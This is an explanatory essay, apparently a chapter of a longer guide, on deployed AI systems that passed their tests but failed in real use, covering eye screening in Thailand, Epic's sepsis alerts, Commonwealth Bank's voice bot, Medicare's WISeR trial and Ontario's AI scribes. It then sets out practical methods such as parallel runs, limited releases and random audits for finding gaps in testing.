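Organisations have released AI systems that did well on the tested part of a task but failed on a part left out of the tests. Few organisations publish what they tested, but outsiders have documented four cases well enough to follow them from the test to the failure. The two older cases involve programs much simpler than today's language models, but they are still useful because their failures arose from lighting, staff time and travel, which a better model doesn't change.

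### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if nobody notices the damage in time. Google developed a program to detect this damage in photographs of the eye. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared the program with human graders on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. The photographs came from the country and the kind of patients the program was meant for, but all of them were clear enough to grade.

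For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed an eye-screening program in use and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. Pupils need darkness to open wide enough for a good photograph, but only two clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. In the first six months, the program left 21% of 1,838 images ungraded. Patients with ungraded images had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long trip and a day without pay. Slow connections also delayed screening, and one clinic that lost its connection for two hours screened 100 people instead of 200. Some nurses expected needless trips and discouraged patients from taking part.

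Refusing to grade a blurred photograph is safer than guessing, so the program may have worked as its designers intended. But a patient whose photograph was refused left without a usable result. A week's trial at one clinic, using the clinic's own nurse, camera, room and internet connection, would probably have revealed the problem if the testers had counted these patients.

A larger study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, did test the program in working clinics. It covers 7,651 patients screened up to March 2020, with a specialist checking every image. The program was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. The clinics referred 2,412 patients, including those with ungradable images, but the accuracy figure doesn't measure how many of them went to their referral appointments.

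### Sepsis alerts in an American hospital

The software company Epic sells hospitals a program that uses patients' records to estimate their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. Epic had reported that the program rated a patient with sepsis as higher risk than one without it 76–83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Hundreds of hospitals used the program before outsiders published a large evaluation of it.

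*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model scored a patient with sepsis above one without it 63% of the time. It missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%). Its score was high enough for an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated in time.

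Epic's published figure measured how well the program ranked patients. A hospital also needed to know how much work the alerts would create and how often doctors would learn something new from them. Any hospital could have found out by calculating the scores for a few months without showing them to staff.

Epic objected that the study left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the program. That is a fair point about the exact numbers, but it also means Epic's own results were a poor guide for hospitals that had not done the tuning. In 2022, Epic revised the program and advised hospitals to train it on their own data first.

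### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In June 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced an AI voice bot that asks callers what they need and passes them to a specialist when necessary, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. In July, the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs. It said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to the Augusta-Margaret River Times' *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*.

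According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, employees instead saw rising call volumes, offers of overtime and team leaders answering phones. The union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank withdrew the cuts. The union had an interest in the outcome, but the bank itself said, in a statement quoted in Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs had not been redundant.

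The bank had counted the calls the bot removed, but it needed to know how much work remained. Even a reduction of 2,000 calls looks too small to justify the cuts. If the 45 employees worked full time, at 38 hours each, they supplied 1,710 hours a week. Handling 2,000 calls would fill those hours only if each call took about 51 minutes. The employees may have done other work as well, but that work would have remained too.

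A better test would have run for several months before anyone's job depended on the result, and measured all the staff time spent on calls, including overtime and team leaders' hours. It could also have sent a random half of callers straight to staff, to separate the bot's effect from a general rise in calls. This is evidence of a bad staffing decision, but we can't judge the bot itself because none of the published accounts shows how well it answered callers.

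### Medicare's approval programme

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. In January 2026, CMS, the agency that runs it, began a trial called WISeR in six states. For 13 services, including some spinal injections, doctors must now request approval in advance if they want assurance that Medicare will pay. Private companies use AI to evaluate the requests, and a clinician must review every refusal.

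Much of the evidence comes from CMS's own records, which the digital-rights group EFF obtained by suing the government. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) reports that Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software would lack some functions and that it had not fully tested the software. One reason it gave was too little time for end-to-end testing with doctors and hospitals. CMS kept the launch date, so Innovaccer planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready.

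The failures that followed were mostly outside the AI's decisions. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, quotes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March:

| Company and state | What CMS wrote |
|---|---|
| Innovaccer, Ohio | The online portal, due on 5 January, was still not working on 5 February |
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three |
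| Zyter, Arizona | The company had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Some letters were blank or incomplete, and the pattern of refusals raised questions |

Zyter replied that its problems "were technical in nature and did not affect the clinical review process". Even if that is true, a patient can't use a decision until someone sends it. One request in the CMS records went unanswered for 83 days.

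Doctors could also get approval and still not be paid. Virtix Health's *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* explains that after each decision, a separate claims processor has to issue a tracking number, which takes another 48 to 72 hours. Medicare won't pay without it. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that some doctors in Arizona had claims refused after approval because of a billing mismatch.

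CMS learned of the faults within weeks from doctors' complaints and weekly status reports, but the public learned of them only through the lawsuit. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) report in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* that EFF released about 1,000 pages in September and over 800 more in October. CMS could have found the faults earlier by having a few clinics in each state submit 50 invented requests through the real portal, then following every request to its letter, tracking number and test payment.

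How much harm patients suffered is less clear. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved. Ohio doctors wrote of patients crying in pain while they waited. These are first-hand accounts, but people with a complaint are more likely to fill in a feedback form. Hanson notes that the CMS letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care.

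### Which failures a missing test caused

A missing test caused a failure if the test would have revealed the problem and the organisation would then have fixed it or delayed the release. The table applies both conditions to the four cases.

| Failure | Part played by the missing test | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Thai patients sent on needless trips | Probably the main cause | The designers may have accepted many refusals for the sake of safety |
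| Sepsis alerts that were mostly wrong | Probably the main cause where hospitals did no test of their own | Hospitals may have skipped the necessary tuning |
| Commonwealth Bank's job cuts | Main cause, by the bank's own account | Calls may have risen for reasons unrelated to the bot |
| Ohio's missing portal | Contributed | CMS knew of the risk and kept the launch date |
| Unsent letters in New Jersey and Arizona | Unknown | The companies had little time to prepare |
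| Questionable refusals in Washington | Unknown | The companies earn money when Medicare doesn't pay |

In Ohio, Innovaccer had already told CMS most of what an end-to-end test would have shown. When managers knowingly accept a risk, the remedy is a rule they can't override, such as one that exempts doctors from needing approval until the portal works.

The companies' financial incentives could plausibly explain the refusals instead. According to CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider Factsheet*, the companies receive a share of the spending they avert. Two of them refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, but a low quality score reduces its payments by only 5–10%. CMS could check whether the refusals were wrong by asking independent doctors to decide a random sample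 of the same requests without seeing the companies' answers. If many refusals proved wrong, better software might not help as long as the companies profited from them.

Changed conditions matter most in the bank's case. The union says management admitted it had not considered that a rise in calls would continue for months. A test in June might have accurately shown less work. That doesn't excuse the decision, because the bank was cutting permanent jobs and needed evidence that the reduction would last. Conditions can also differ between a test and real use without anyone noticing, as may have happened with Amsterdam's Smart Check.

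### Why the gaps stay open

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how a procurement agency chose AI scribes, which turn recordings of medical appointments into notes. Each company received the same two simulated recordings. Medical professionals then found that, of the 20 products the agency approved, 12 had recorded the wrong drug, 9 had invented something, such as a referral that nobody mentioned, and 17 had missed details of the patient's mental health in at least one recording.

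The test found the errors, but all 20 passed because the accuracy of the notes was worth only 20 of 530 points. A presence in Ontario was worth 159, so a company that wanted the contract had more to gain from being there than from improving its notes. The pass mark was 371, and no single criterion had a minimum. A product could therefore have scored zero for accuracy, security and control of bias and still have received up to 437 points.

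Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) quotes a consultant, Will Falk, as objecting that the audit covers products from 2024 and that every serious user expects clinicians to check the notes. Newer products may well be better. But the auditor found that doctors didn't have to confirm that they had checked the notes, and the earlier experiments on human review give little reason to assume that they catch most errors. More than 5,000 physicians take part in the programme, and Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* says nobody has reported harm to a patient. The audit is therefore good evidence that the selection process was bad, but not that patients were injured.

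Gaps also persist because the organisation that runs the system often doesn't do the extra work. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who regularly drives two and a half hours for a spinal injection. In February, the clinic told Curry that the injection now needed approval, so he had to return about a month later and spent ten hours on the road across the two trips. CMS measures whether companies answer within three days, which leaves out Curry's driving time. Washington hospitals hired staff to handle the new paperwork. At Commonwealth Bank, team leaders took the extra calls, so any count that covered only ordinary call-centre staff would have made the bot look better.

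Finally, the people who could correct a mistake can take months to learn of it. In the invented benefit office, a tenant wrongly refused in January might appeal in February and win in July. By then the system would have processed another 60,000 applications. Managers who saw few successful appeals in the spring might conclude that the system was working well.

### How teams test agents already in use

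Many teams that run AI agents know that their tests are incomplete. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the developers of 86 agents in real use or in pilots. They collected the data between April and November 2025 and first published the study that December.

Fifteen of the 20 teams had no evaluation set. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. The other five built their own sets, four of them from existing material such as logs and support tickets. Some teams in regulated fields took months to collect and label the data. In the survey, 39% of respondents compared their agent with the software or people it might replace, and 26% said no meaningful comparison existed.

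Human judgement was the most common evaluation method, used by 74% of respondents, followed by AI judges at 52% and fixed rules at 42%. Only 31 people answered this question, so the percentages are rough. Human judgement makes sense for work that a program can't score, but an organisation that relies on it needs to know what share of errors its reviewers miss.

The teams made up for weak tests by limiting what their agents could do. Sixty-eight percent of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Just over half served the organisation's own employees, who can spot mistakes more easily and suffer less from them. One team's agent could write reports about software faults but couldn't change the live system.

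These limits probably prevented many failures, but they also make the agents' record a poor guide to what would happen if the limits were removed. An organisation that removes the human check after a year without trouble is releasing a system it hasn't tested. The sample also largely leaves out teams whose agents failed early, because Pan and colleagues looked for agents that had reached users and mostly found them through professional contacts. The study is therefore better evidence of how successful teams work than of which methods made them successful.

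In seven of the 20 interviews, incomplete test coverage was a recurring problem, and experts had to review the agent's work while the team built a test set from scratch. One team whose AI agent handled insurance work learned of mistakes only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses or late approvals for patients. An organisation can find many omissions sooner by looking for them before and after release.

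### Running the system in parallel

In a parallel run, the AI system handles real work as it arrives but can't affect anything. People do the same work as usual, without seeing the system's results, and testers compare the two sets of results. Unlike a replay of old cases, a parallel run includes the current mix of applications, the current rules and any problems in the current records.

Suppose the invented office does this for a month. Caseworkers decide all 10,000 applications, while the system writes its proposals, payments and letters to a sealed copy of the databases. The system gets 920 proposals wrong and the caseworkers get 300 decisions wrong. Both are wrong on 100 applications, and they make the same mistake on 60 of those.

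| Result in the invented parallel run | Applications |
|---|---|
| Only the system is wrong | 820 |
| Only the caseworker is wrong | 200 |
| Both are wrong, in different ways | 40 |
| Both are wrong in the same way | 60 |
| Both are right | 8,880 |

The system and the caseworkers disagree on 1,060 applications. If the testers assumed that the caseworkers were always right, they would blame the system for 1,060 errors instead of 920. An independent person therefore has to settle each disagreement, which would take 530 hours at half an hour each. The testers should also check a random sample of the agreements. In a sample of 300, they should expect to find about two mistakes made by both the system and the caseworkers.

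The disagreements can reveal kinds of cases that the evaluation set is missing. If 30 of them involve tenants who share a flat and the set includes no such tenants, the office has found an omission before it harmed anyone.

A parallel run can't show how applicants would respond to the system's letters, or whether caseworkers would catch its errors. It also saves no time while it lasts. The office could reduce the extra work by running the system on a random fifth of applications for longer, which would also cover more of the year.

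### Releasing to a limited group

Once a system has passed its gates, the organisation can let it act on a small share of real cases. Companies often start with their own employees or with easy work. The invented office cannot start with its employees because its applicants are members of the public, and a release limited to renewals would not show how the system handles appeals.

It could instead pick 5% of applications at random. That gives 500 a month, including about 350 renewals, 100 new claims, 40 cases with conflicting records and 10 appeals. If a serious fault affects one application in 1,000, the sample has a 39% chance of including it at least once in one month and a 78% chance in three. A full release would produce about ten such failures in the first month.

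Random selection also lets the office measure work that has moved elsewhere. If the 500 applicants in the limited release phone the office 150 times and the other 9,500 phone 1,900 times, the rates are 0.3 and 0.2 calls per application. A full release would then bring about 1,000 more calls a month. Commonwealth Bank could have used a comparison like this before it announced the job cuts.

The office should decide in advance what would make it stop the release and how long to wait before expanding it. It should wait until the first deadlines, payments and appeals have passed. Two weeks would be too short, because an applicant who can't read a letter may not discover a problem until the next payment doesn't arrive. The office also needs enough caseworkers to take over every application if it stops the release.

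### Checking successes as well as complaints

Complaints come from people who notice a mistake and know how to object. In the invented office, applicants appeal 28% of wrong decisions, but those who need an interpreter appeal only 10% of theirs. If the office added test cases only from appeals, its evaluation set would slowly fill with the problems of the applicants most likely to appeal.

Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed handle a similar problem by sending doubtful answers to experts and also checking a random sample of the answers in which an AI judge has high confidence. The benefit office, which rechecks a random one in 50 approved proposals, should likewise sample from all closed applications, including those closed because the applicant didn't reply. An auditor would check the decision, confirm that any money reached the right account, and phone the applicant to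 ask whether they understood the letter.

If 7.45% of applications go wrong, the office should expect about 15 failures among the 200 it checks each month. One month of checks would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate, with a margin of error of about 3.7 percentage points. After six months, the margin would be 1.5 points. The office can use each failure immediately, though, by checking whether its evaluation set has a similar case.

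### Turning an incident into a family of cases

Suppose an audit finds that the system paid the single parent's benefit into the old joint account. The office could copy that file into its evaluation set, but developers might then fix the one file, for example by making the system always choose the newest account. A family of related cases makes such a shortcut visible:

- the same two accounts, listed in the opposite order;
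- an applicant who has gone back to using the older account;
- a new account that appears only in a letter from the applicant;
- a closed account, so that the bank returns the money;
- two current accounts, so that the system has to ask.

The testers could show developers the original file and the first three variations, and keep the last two hidden for release decisions. The hidden cases should differ in substance from the visible ones, because if only the names and amounts changed, a system with a narrow fix would pass both. Once developers have seen a hidden case, for instance because someone used it to explain a failed release, it joins the visible ones and the testers need a new hidden case.

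The testers should weight the new family of cases by its share of real applications, as they would any other oversampled kind. The five cases also resemble each other, so passing all of them is weaker evidence than passing five unrelated ones.

The office should then add the missing situation to its list of steps and check whether other steps have the same gap. If the payment step can confuse two accounts, the letter step may confuse two addresses. The office should also search its past payments for other applicants with an old account on file, since one known failure may be one of many, as with the appeals in Luton. It should make sure those applicants have their money before the developers turn their cases into tests.
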